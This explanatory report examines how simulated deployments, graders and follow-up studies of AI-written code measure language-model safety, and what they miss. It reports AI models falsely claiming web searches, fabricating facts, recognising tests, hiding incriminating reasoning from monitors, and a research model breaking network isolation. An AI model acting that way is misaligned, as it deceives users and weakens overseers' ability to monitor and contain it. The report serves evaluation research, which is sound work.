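# Missing real-world outcome signals in synthetic AI deployment

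## What a simulated deployment is and where it stops

Companies test each new large language model before release, often with a fixed set of questions that have known answers. They may also use synthetic deployment, which runs the model in conditions meant to resemble real use to learn how it would behave after release. The model might talk to a simulated customer, send requests to a simulated search engine or database, or work on an isolated copy of a software project. This exposes no customers to the model's mistakes, and the developer can repeat a run thousands of times with small changes.

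Each run leaves a transcript, the full record of messages, tool calls, tool replies and, where the developer keeps it, the model's written reasoning. The transcript ends when the conversation or task ends. Much of what people want to know about an AI system happens after that, such as whether a patient recovers, an investor loses money, or code that passed its tests fails a month later. An outcome is what happens in the world because the model acted or someone acted on its output. An outcome signal is information about an outcome that the developer receives and can trace to the model. Synthetic deployments can produce any number of transcripts but, almost by construction, no outcome signals.

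### The parts of a synthetic deployment

The simplest simulated deployment is a conversation between two language models, the model under test and a simulated user. The developer gives the simulated user a role and a goal, and it writes messages until it reaches the goal or runs out of turns. For example, it might play an accounts clerk who wants a duplicate invoice removed but leaves out the invoice number until the model asks for it. A developer with plenty of past traffic can skip the simulated user and have the new model write the next reply in old conversations, which is the method in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

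Current models can search the web, edit files, query databases and send messages by writing tool calls that software carries out. Running an untested model on live tools is risky, and because those tools change from day to day, runs a week apart would not be comparable. A tool simulator avoids both problems. It is a language model that reads each tool call and writes a plausible reply in place of the real tool. If the model under test asks for a customer's payment history, for example, the simulator makes one up.

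*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys simulated users and tool simulators together under the name "text world model". A text world model is a function M that takes the current state s and an action a and returns a written description of the next state, s′ = M(s, a). The state might be a dialogue so far or the contents of a terminal window, and the next state might be a user's reply, a web page or an error message. Under this definition, a simulated user and a tool simulator differ only in which part of the world they predict.

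In a closed software environment, a program computes the replies instead of a language model predicting them. The developer sets up a sealed machine with a code repository, a suite of tests, and perhaps a database, and the model under test runs real commands there. Li and colleagues also distinguish a language model that predicts the next state from a program that calculates it. They argue that where a domain has precise rules, running code gives more reproducible results and enforces constraints better. Free-form text only weakly enforces consistency, so a tool simulator may report an order as shipped and have no record of it ten steps later. Code is limited too, because it does only what somebody programmed it to do.

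The grader comes last and labels the transcript as acceptable or not. It can be a rule ("all tests pass"), a person, or another language model with written instructions. In each case, it judges events that happened before the run ended.

### From an output to an outcome signal

An outcome signal requires five steps. The model produces an output, someone acts on it or the model acts itself, the world changes, someone notices the change, and a report of it reaches the developer, who traces it to the model.

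In a hypothetical example, a subscription company asks a coding agent to fix its billing service, which fails to charge customers when the payment provider responds slowly. The agent writes a patch that retries the charge after a timeout. Payment providers often prevent duplicate charges by having the sender attach a request number and treating requests with the same number as one. But the patch generates a new number for each attempt. If the provider charges the card but responds late, the service sends a second request that the provider cannot recognise as a repeat, and the customer pays twice.

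The company's test suite contains a fake payment provider that immediately accepts or refuses each charge. The patch passes every test, and an engineer reads it, finds it reasonable and merges it. Nothing goes wrong for some weeks, because traffic is light and the real provider answers in time. Then, on the first of the month, the service bills every customer on the same night, the provider slows down, and some customers pay twice.

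A few days later one of them reads her bank statement and writes to the support desk. Others never check theirs. The support desk refunds her and may well do nothing more. Before the AI developer can learn anything, someone at the company has to connect the refunds, find the patch, know that a model wrote it, and tell the developer. The developer then has to match the report to a model version and, ideally, to the transcript in which the agent chose to generate a new number each time. If any of these steps fails, the customers have still lost money (an outcome), but the developer has no outcome signal.

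The different kinds of test leave this story at different places.

| Test | What it shows about the billing patch | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated user | The patch as text, and the agent's explanation of it | When the simulated user accepts the answer |
| Tool simulator | The patch, plus a predicted reply to the command that installs it | At that reply; no billing service runs and no card exists |
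| Closed software environment | The patch, its installation on a sealed copy, and real test results | When the tests finish; the fake provider never answers late |
| Any of these with a grader | A label for the whole run | At the label, which comes before the first monthly billing |

A simulated user could write "merged it, works fine, thanks", and a tool simulator could report a successful installation, but both lines would be predictions about text. In Li and colleagues' notation, the simulation applies M once for each action of the agent and then stops. The double charge comes many states later, after actions by an engineer, a payment provider and several thousand customers, which the simulation does not use M to compute.

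With more effort, the builder of a closed environment can make it catch more known kinds of failure, and should. The builder could add a provider that sometimes answers late, simulate a month in a few seconds, and catch the fault before any engineer sees the patch. But someone has to think of the late answer beforehand, and an engineer who had thought of it would probably have put it into the company's own test suite. The consequences a developer most needs to know about are often ones that no one thought to include in the environment.

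The transcript also contains some information. A careful grader who knows payment systems could read the patch, see the fresh request number and reject it. That judgement of how well the agent did the task is a process measure, and it amounts to a forecast that code like this tends to charge people twice. The passing test suite is a surrogate, an early and easily observed measure that stands in for the later outcome. Either can be a good or bad guide, and finding out which requires comparing it with observed outcomes at least once.

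Releasing an AI system makes outcome signals possible but doesn't guarantee them. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, argue that tests before release give only a narrow view of a system, and then list reasons why monitoring it afterwards is also hard. The correct answers needed to score a system may arrive late or never. Failures can also come from the data pipeline around the model or the connections between the system's parts; in the billing case, the company could plausibly blame the slow provider or the engineer who approved the patch. They also explain that ordinary users see a system only from the outside and contribute incident reports, while the developer's staff can inspect its internals. The customer in the billing case sees the second charge but has no access to the transcript, which the AI developer may hold without being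 able to see her bank account.

### Why outside use may shrink

Many people act on the outputs of a widely used public model, and some of them complain when things go wrong. Internal deployment, a developer's use of its own model inside the company before or without public release, involves far fewer people, whose jobs are much more alike. Staff at an AI company will notice when a model's patch breaks their own systems, but their work rarely involves following its medical or investment advice. If the strongest models spend more time in internal deployment, developers will have to rely more on synthetic deployment to cover situations that staff don't encounter.

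There is some evidence of movement in that direction. On 17 September 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported that figure from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) gives the details. The 26% is for August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records of July 2026, had Claude study how staff and AI carried them out, and had a separate Claude grader place them on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is the level just below full autonomy, where the AI does most of the work from a high-level instruction and people supervise. None of the measured work reached full autonomy. The figure is therefore based on labels from the company's own model, and it measures who does the work, not how well the results held up afterwards.

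METR, a Berkeley non-profit, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR identified three recent unreleased Anthropic models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training finished in July, in August–September and in September–October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

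It is debatable whether three finished training runs count as three generations. 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026) gives Model 4 a score of 178.6 on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks, against 174.5 for Opus 5.5 and 172.5 for Mythos 5.1, both public models. Model 4's lead over Opus 5.5 is about twice Opus 5.5's lead over Mythos 5.1. Outsiders cannot check much of the explanation for the speed-up, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details could help others go faster. He also conceded that outsiders struggle to judge the rate of progress because most of the research happens inside the leading companies.

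Even with those doubts, the dates leave little time to learn from outcomes. The training runs ended roughly one to two months apart, and the billing patch took a month to fail. If Model 2 had written the patch in August, the first double charges would have appeared around the time Model 3 was finished, and a complaint would have taken weeks more to reach anyone who could act on it. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic has since introduced a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new model to improve future ones. That is long enough to grade a great many transcripts, but a monthly billing run might not happen in that time.

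On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which reported results from an "internal frontier model" that outsiders could not use. The company said it was working to release the model responsibly. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* counted 722 manuscripts from the model, which had received about 4,000 problems. Press accounts still described the model as unreleased on 24 November.

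Mathematics suits this arrangement better than almost any other subject. A program called Lean can check a formal proof line by line, OpenAI released formal versions of many of the proofs, and a correct proof stays correct. Outsiders can therefore judge part of the output without the model, but they cannot judge how the model behaves. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, drew that distinction in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, saying he would treat claims that a single agent solved problems in one attempt as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others replicate the results. A billing patch has no equivalent of Lean that covers failures at the payment provider.

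Some people at Anthropic and OpenAI want to go further and keep the strongest models in-house. Mills (2026) reported this for Axios in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drawing on more than two dozen unnamed sources. The options under debate include internal use only and release for limited purposes such as business work, science and mathematics, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). The article adds that neither company has formally decided to stop development or public release. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

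OpenAI now requires the training environments of its frontier models to have no internet connection. The rule came after an internal research model broke through its network isolation and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The rule makes sense as a safety measure, but it probably also means that simulated tools will replace live ones more often.

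However, companies still sell access to their models, and outside use has continued. Vadlamani and colleagues describe a race in which developers have strong incentives to deploy quickly, and Palazzolo, in *Anthropic Readies Model That Reads Users' Intentions Better*, counted more than a dozen new models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google within a single month. The slowdown may also help, because slower turnover leaves more time for late consequences to appear. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reported that Anthropic has moved the first stage of training for its next model from November to January. So far the evidence supports a lag, in which the strongest model has few outside users for weeks or months while somewhat weaker ones have many. The lag could lengthen if research inside the companies keeps accelerating, or if those who favour internal use prevail.

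Synthetic deployment would then matter more, and how far it can be relied on depends on two questions. The first is which safety signals need an observed outcome and which a grader can judge from a transcript alone. The second is whether any simulation can supply the outcomes that are needed. For the billing patch, the second question is whether a simulator would ever produce a late response from the payment provider unless someone had asked for one.

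## What can be read from a transcript, and what cannot

Whether a grader can substitute for an observed outcome depends on what the grader needs to know. Sometimes the transcript contains all the necessary information. In other cases, the grader would also need to run the output, know a fact about the user, or find out what other people did afterwards. The table sorts safety signals by what someone needs to detect them.

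| Needed to see the signal | One example | Another example |
|---|---|---|
| The transcript alone | The reply contains content that the developer bans | The model claims a web search that it never ran |
| A machine to run the output on | Code fails a test | A clean-up script deletes files that the user wanted to keep |
| Facts about the user or the world that the transcript omits | The user has an allergy and didn't mention it | Whether the user followed the advice |
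| Other people's reactions, or the sum of many conversations | A colleague takes an email that the model drafted as an insult | Hundreds of tenants send a housing office the same letter, and the staff stop reading them |

A false claim about using a tool is one of the easiest signals to catch, because the transcript lists every tool call. If the model writes that it searched the web and the transcript contains no search, the claim is false. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its flagship model, describes a similar test. OpenAI set tasks that call for a search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the model's final message failed to disclose this. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed to disclose it ten times as often as Astra.

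Other misbehaviour is visible only to a grader who can read the model's written reasoning. OpenAI counts a fact as fabricated when the model presents it as true although its reasoning indicates otherwise. Outsiders usually can't see the reasoning, and without it the same reply looks like an ordinary mistake. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested how much this matters by withholding the reasoning from their grader. The average error in their estimates of how often OpenAI's models misbehave rose only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

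Graders also misjudge things that are visible in the transcript. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on a test for hateful content, against 0.943 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI investigated, and its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) attributes the low score to requests to translate hateful text, a use its policy allows. More careful reading can fix that kind of error.

Running a model's output reveals errors that a reader may miss, such as a function that crashes on an empty list. Running an agent in a test environment likewise shows what it does to a user's files. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI added simulated user changes to a task environment and checked whether the model overwrote them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for preserving the changes, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5. Both models scored 0.44 for preserving the changes and completing the task correctly.

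Such tests can catch only the failures that their environment can produce. For example, the double charge from the billing patch stays in the table's third row until someone adds the late response to the test.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much missing facts about the user matter. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro common questions about health and money, modelled on Reddit posts. People who reported professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. High vulnerability meant several problems at once, such as heavy debt, chronic illness and isolation. A language model then scored each answer for safety from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a client whose profile it was given.

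The answers were identical in both rounds, but the average score for highly vulnerable clients fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For clients with low vulnerability, the score without a profile was, if anything, too strict.

Real users might mention their circumstances, which could close the gap. To test this, the team added one, three or five facts about the client to each question. One version used the facts that regular chatbot users said they would be most likely to disclose, and another used the facts that professionals considered most relevant to safe advice. Neither version fully closed the gap.

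A language model assigned these scores, and the team did not check them against human judgements at scale. The size of the drop could partly reflect how the judge model reacts to any description of a person in trouble. The clients were also imaginary, so nobody acted on the advice. The direction of the effect is more reliable, because it was the same for all three models and both subjects. Facts missing from a typical transcript can change a grader's label a lot.

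Signals that depend on other people are even harder to read from a transcript. The tenants' letter in the table may be a good one, and someone who reads a single transcript has no reason to object to it. Someone who reads several hundred could notice the repetition, but would still have to guess how the housing office reacts, because simulations rarely include one. Kempermann and colleagues cite earlier work that distinguishes a model's capabilities from its interaction with people and its effects on whole systems. They argue that most safety evaluations assess only the model.

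### From flags to harm

Suppose a grader reads every conversation and flags the ones it finds unacceptable. The rate of harm then has two parts:

Harm rate = P(flag) × P(harm | flag) + P(no flag) × P(harm | no flag)

Here P(harm | flag) is the probability that harm follows a flagged conversation, and P(harm | no flag) is the probability that it follows an unflagged one. Graders estimate only P(flag), and P(no flag) is 1 − P(flag). The other two probabilities depend on what happened after the conversation ended.

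In an invented example, a grader flags 10 of 100,000 conversations. Harm follows 5% of the flagged conversations and 1 in 10,000 of the rest. On average, harm would then follow about 10 unflagged conversations and 0.5 flagged ones.

- Flagged: 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 harms
- Not flagged: 99,990 × 0.0001 ≈ 10 harms
- Total: about 10.5 harms

A conversation that this grader flags is 500 times as likely to end in harm as one it doesn't flag. But almost all conversations are unflagged, so flagged ones still account for only about one in twenty harms.

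Suppose a new model halves the number of flags to 5. Expected harms fall by around 2%, from 10.5 to about 10.25. But suppose the new model is also more persuasive, so that more people act on its ordinary mistakes, and harm after unflagged conversations rises from 1 to 1.2 in 10,000. Expected harms are then about 12.2, a sixth more than with the old model, even though the flag rate has halved.

If harm instead followed only one in a million unflagged conversations, those conversations would contribute 0.1 harms and the flagged ones 0.5, so the grader would have flagged the conversations behind most of the harm. For some categories, such as sexual content involving children, the text itself is most of the harm, and an accurate grader's flag rate comes close to the harm rate. The harm from overconfident medical advice depends a lot on who reads it and what they do next.

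A developer can't tell which of these situations it is in by grading more transcripts. If it knows only that the grader flags 10 conversations in 100,000, the formula allows any harm rate from 0 to 100%.

### The single case and the average

Outside knowledge can fill only some of the gaps in a transcript. Suppose a man with a toothache asks what he can take, and the model suggests the amoxicillin left over from an earlier infection without asking about allergies. A reader can look up that amoxicillin is a kind of penicillin, but no reader, however expert, can tell from the transcript whether the man is allergic to it or will take it.

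Conversations like his do have an average rate of harm, though, because some share of the people are allergic and follow the advice, and some of those people end up in hospital. Let p(T) be the probability of harm given everything in a transcript T. Even someone who knew p(T) exactly would not know what happens to this man. But the average of p(T) over all conversations is the harm rate, so a developer who knew p could forecast a new model's harm rate from transcripts alone. The flag formula is a crude version of this in which p takes only two values.

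Estimating p requires outcome data, so someone must have compared transcripts of this kind with what happened to the people in them. A doctor who grades the toothache answer already has some of the evidence needed, from decades of outcome data on penicillin. Textbooks are much less help in predicting how people respond to a chatbot, such as how many would take the pills and how many would ring a dentist first.

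The link between the grader's label and the real outcome can also change over time. People may act on a more convincing model's advice more often, so a value of p from last year's model may be too low for this year's. Somebody therefore has to recheck from time to time how well the label works as a surrogate for the outcome, which takes many cases when harm is rare. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a developer who tracked the outcomes of 10,000 unflagged conversations would see no harm about 37% of the time.

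### How Deployment Simulation works

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, published in June 2026, tests a model before release by replaying old conversations. This ties the test more closely to real use than simulated users can. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take a random sample of recent conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply.

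The graders are GPT-5 Thinking models with a fixed instruction for each of 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven categories concern banned content and sensitive conversations, such as harassment, extremism or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine mostly concern deception, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to work in the background. The share of new replies that the graders put in a category is the forecast for that category. An automated audit also searches the replies for misbehaviour outside these categories. After release, the same graders label a sample of the new model's real replies, and the team compares the resulting rates with the forecasts.

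Williams and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They included only users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models, and left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and use through the API. The results therefore cover a large part of the models' use, but probably not uses such as a company's billing software.

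### How well the forecasts did

A release decision may depend on whether a type of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with OpenAI's existing test, which uses past prompts that had provoked misbehaviour. They could compare the two on nine content categories over three releases, or 27 cases. In 13 of those cases the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the older test in 7. The simulation's one error was to predict a fall in sexual content for GPT-5.2, where the rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies. Across all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the older test in 16.

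The forecast rates also tracked the measured ones. Across 60 pairs (20 categories in three releases), the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where an error by a factor of two counts the same for rare and common behaviours. OpenAI puts the median error at a factor of 1.5. The correlation slightly overstates the forecasts' accuracy because the rates vary so widely. In GPT-5.4's real traffic, they ranged from about 2 per 100,000 for reasoning about being in a test to 322 per 100,000 for fabricated facts, so a forecaster who knew only which behaviours are common and which are rare would also get a high correlation.

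A baseline that assumes no change from the previous model is harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer than this baseline in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score over all 20 was no better. It did better in the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, coming closer in 8 of them.

The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The previous model's rate had been 11.0, so assuming no change would have been much closer. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live system. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the live system, the worst error would have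 been a factor of about 2.5. They also say that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

For GPT-5.4, the main results use forecasts that the team registered on 20 April 2026, after the model's release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The team had registered a first set before release, then improved its simulation and registered this second one.

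### What the check compared

Williams and colleagues call the measurements after release "production rates" and their predictions "outcome-blinded", but the outcomes are grader labels. They forecast the share of replies that will be flagged by grading simulated replies, then compare it with the share of real replies that the same graders flag. Both shares estimate P(flag), so the comparison validates forecasts of the model's behaviour. It doesn't validate forecasts of harm, because it uses neither P(harm | flag) nor P(harm | no flag). Sheahan and Carroll's "real-world failure rates" likewise come from a GPT-5 grader's labels of real conversations.

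The simulated replies could not have produced outcomes, because no user receives them. If the man with the toothache wrote to ChatGPT in January, he read the old model's answer, and the new model's answer went only to a grader. The real replies after release reached people, some of whom presumably acted on them. But the graders labelled only the model's final reply, and the team collected no data on what users did next.

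The right way to test a forecast is to use the same graders on simulated and real traffic, since different graders would add differences of their own. But this hides any mistake the graders make consistently. Suppose a model fabricates facts in 200 of every 100,000 replies, and the grader catches half of them in both the simulation and real traffic. The forecast and the measured rate will both be 100 per 100,000, so the forecast will look perfect even though the true rate is twice as high.

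OpenAI's figures suggest that estimated harassment rates depend heavily on how they are measured. Before release, the company estimated that graders would mark 56 of every 100,000 GPT-5.5 replies as possible harassment. Its estimate for the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 8.6. When OpenAI simulated both models with its newer process, it found no significant difference in harassment, so most of the drop probably came from changes in how it simulates and grades. The company also said that, because of such changes, it could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against real traffic.

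### What the forecasts are good for

It is still useful to estimate P(flag) before release, but older tests do this poorly, partly because models can often tell when they are being tested and may behave differently. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as real use or tests. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 99% for every traditional test they tried. Good behaviour in the simulation is therefore much better evidence of good behaviour after release than good behaviour in a traditional test.

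The real conversations also contain requests that no test designer would think to write, and these are often vague or incomplete, as real people's requests tend to be. This helps in finding new problems. Williams and colleagues report that the automated audit would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it.

Outsiders can use a weaker version of the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 released with users' consent. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent private data. The method works much worse for agents. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger in the six categories closest to agent work than in the others, probably because WildChat consists mostly of short chats.

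The method also misses rare events. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and recommends using it alongside adversarial testing. Because it simulates a single reply, it can also miss harm that builds up as a user and a model respond to each other, although Williams and colleagues found no meaningful gain from simulating several turns in early trials.

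Developers can at least use a change in the flag rate to decide where to look. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation predicted that banned sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that bad responses to delusional or manic users would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI concluded that the first change did not materially alter the model's overall risk. That conclusion may well be right, but it depends on how much harm follows a flagged reply, which the simulation doesn't estimate.

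In September 2026 OpenAI used the method on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, with a tool simulator. GPT-6 Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. The flags depend on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information there, based mostly on tests that told it to evade monitoring. Some of the drop could therefore be because misbehaviour became harder to detect. But Astra also caused fewer unintended results in simulated workplace applications (3.4% of runs against 18.8% for Sol, without extra instructions on when to ask for approval), so much of the improvement is probably real. OpenAI describes the coding result as an additional signal about risk inside the company, not a direct measure of safety for outside users.

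## Code that breaks after it is merged

Software is the easiest field in which to trace the consequences of an AI's output, because version-control systems such as Git record every change to a project, called a commit, with its author and date. A researcher can see that an agent wrote a line in May and that somebody repaired it in August. These records don't show any money that customers lost in between, but a repair is often a sign that something went wrong after the agent's transcript ended.

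### What each check adds

The first check is usually a set of unit tests, small programs that run a piece of code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They cover only the inputs that somebody thought to include, and they can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that in benchmarks built from real projects, programmers wrote the tests to check one particular change, so a different solution that works equally well may fail them.

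A human reviewer can then ask whether the code solves the right problem and fits the rest of the project. The best measurement of how much this review adds is in METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). A pull request (PR) is a proposed change that a project's maintainers can accept (merge) or refuse. METR used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects, which scores an agent's patch by running tests on it. Four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents, 265 of which had passed the tests, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged.

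The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so review is a noisy check. Even after adjusting for that noise, METR found that maintainers would have refused about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some of these refusals were about style, but in other cases the patch had not solved the problem or had broken other code. Maintainers also reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 problems, and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one.

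The gap may well be smaller now, since the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each agent had one attempt with no feedback, whereas human contributors usually get to revise. METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the complaints. The refusals also don't measure real-world outcomes, because nobody merged the refused patches to see what would happen.

Merging combines the new code with everyone else's, and an automated build then shows whether the whole program still compiles. The billing patch failed in production, where code also has to handle real inputs, real traffic and other companies' systems. After that, other programmers read, extend and repair the code, sometimes for years. They find faults too rare to appear in the first weeks, and they learn whether the code is easy to change, which users can't see.

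### What happened to AI-written code

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed individual lines of code in 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026. They attributed a commit to an agent if its author name, email address or signature matched a known tool, and treated the other commits as human. For each new line, they checked whether a later commit changed or deleted it. They sorted those later commits by purpose, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, using file types, commit messages and, in unclear cases, a language model.

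Overall, programmers changed agent lines about as often as human lines. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which lines of the same age are changed, was 1.11 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45). But the reasons differed. Agent lines had a 46% higher rate of corrective changes (bug fixes, security fixes and reverts) and a 45% higher rate of bug fixes alone. These estimates account for the fact that a line removed for another reason, such as to make room for a feature, can no longer be fixed.

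After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines, an absolute difference of only 1.3 percentage points. The confidence interval for the 46% estimate runs from 2% to 108%, so the true relative difference could be negligible or more than twice as large.

The gap opened in the first few weeks, and the two curves then ran roughly parallel. A developer that tracked its model's merged code for a month or two might therefore see much of the difference in bug fixes, even if rarer faults took longer to appear. Xia and Miller also found that for each additional 10 percentage points of pull requests that a project merged without review, agents' burden of later changes relative to humans' was about 6% higher. This is only an association, and the six project characteristics they examined explained about 6% of the variation between projects.

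A smaller study, *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026), suggests the opposite. It took 508 files created by agents and 508 created by humans, from the same 100 popular projects and the same period, and followed them for at least six months. In the first month, the agent files received about half as many commits as the human files. By the end of January 2026, they had received 181 bug-fix commits, against 284 for the human files. Humans made 83% of all later commits to the agent files. Sawada and colleagues warn that few changes don't necessarily mean good code, because developers may avoid files they find hard to understand, and some files may hardly be used.

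Revert rates also differ between agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) examined 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, of which humans opened 4,027 and five commercial agents opened the rest. For each merged pull request, the study took the file that had changed most and searched the next 90 days of commits to it for messages announcing a revert (the undoing of a change). It found a revert for 11.5% of human pull requests, 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by Cognition's Devin. The rates for GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code did not differ clearly from the human rate.

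Codex's advantage is less certain than it looks, because many of its pull requests must come from projects with no human comparison. The revert comparison included 17,756 pull requests from Codex alone, but the human ones came from 810 projects that agents also worked on, where all five agents together had 9,750. The search could also pick up the revert of someone else's change to the same file, which may partly explain why even the human rate is so high.

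Public projects rarely record how many computing resources their code uses. Tran, Lewis and colleagues at Google (2026) had such records for *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, their study of a large company that they don't name. The company's tools log whether AI or a person produced each byte as the code is written. The study covers 3.52 million code changes from April 2025 to April 2026, and its detailed comparisons focus on C++, which programmers often choose when speed matters.

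AI changes failed their builds about 1.3 times as often as human ones, and reviewers raised nearly twice as many objections that had to be settled before submission. After the code was merged, engineers reverted AI changes about 0.9 times as often as human ones. But over the year, the compute used by functions written mostly by AI grew to 1.31 times its starting level, compared with 1.25 times for mostly human functions. Memory use grew to 1.36 times its starting level for the mostly AI functions and 1.25 times for the mostly human ones.

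Tran and colleagues trace much of this to coding habits. The AI code contained about twice as many hand-written loops, called the company's optimised shared libraries less often, and copied data needlessly. Such code returns the right answers, so it passes its tests and nobody has an urgent reason to revert it. The team found no clear link between review effort and how much inefficient code survived. The data can't separate old models from new ones, and engineers may have used AI for different kinds of work.

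*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of public code, examined 302,579 AI-authored commits from 6,299 projects but did not compare them with human commits. It looked for technical debt, meaning shortcuts that save time now but create work later, using programs that scan code for known bad patterns without running it. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one issue, and 22.7% of the issues the team could track were still present in the latest version of the project. Nearly 90% of the issues were "code smells" such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but rarely break it.

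AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they added. More worryingly, they added about 1.5 times as many security issues as they removed. But a scanner's warning is only a proxy for failure, and when two of the researchers checked 99 warnings by hand, about 14% were false alarms. Without a human baseline, it's also hard to know whether 22.7% is high.

In one of the cases, Devin added a call in the popular project Firecrawl that used an undefined variable, so the program would raise an error whenever it reached that line. The maintainer fixed it 42 days later, though a test that ran the function would have caught it on the first day.

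### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Code followed | How AI authorship was established | Follow-up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and Miller | Lines in 182 open-source projects | Names and signatures on commits | Up to 13 months | Similar total changes, 46% higher rate of corrective ones |
| Sawada and colleagues | 1,016 new files in 100 open-source projects | Committer's name, excluding Codex | At least 6 months | Fewer changes and fewer bug fixes |
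| Kraishan | 37,623 pull requests in 2,807 open-source projects | Labels in a public dataset | 90 days | Fewer reverts for Codex, more for Devin |
| Tran and colleagues | 3.52 million changes at one company | Logs made while the code was written | 12 months | Fewer reverts, more build failures, faster-growing running costs |
| Liu and colleagues | 302,579 commits in 6,299 open-source projects | Names and signatures on commits | To the latest version | 22.7% of issues remain, no human comparison |

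Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. Suppose an engineer traces the double charges to the billing patch and corrects it with a two-line commit. Xia and Miller would record a bug fix. Kraishan would record another commit to the file but no revert. Tran and colleagues' revert rate and computing costs would barely change, and Liu and colleagues' scanners probably have no rule against a new request number. Sawada and colleagues would leave the case out, because the agent edited an existing file rather than creating one. If the support desk refunded the customers and nobody looked for the cause, none of the five studies would record a fault in the patch.

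The mix of agents matters too. Codex accounts for about two thirds of the agent pull requests in Kraishan's data and has the lowest revert rate, but Sawada and colleagues had to exclude it because its name doesn't appear on commits. Both studies cover agents from before August 2025, while Xia and Miller's data continue to May 2026.

The open-source studies count a model's code as human-written if a programmer pastes it in and commits it under their own name. This puts AI code in the human comparison group and probably makes AI and human code look more alike than they are. Logging authorship as the code is written mostly avoids the problem, but few outside researchers could get such logs.

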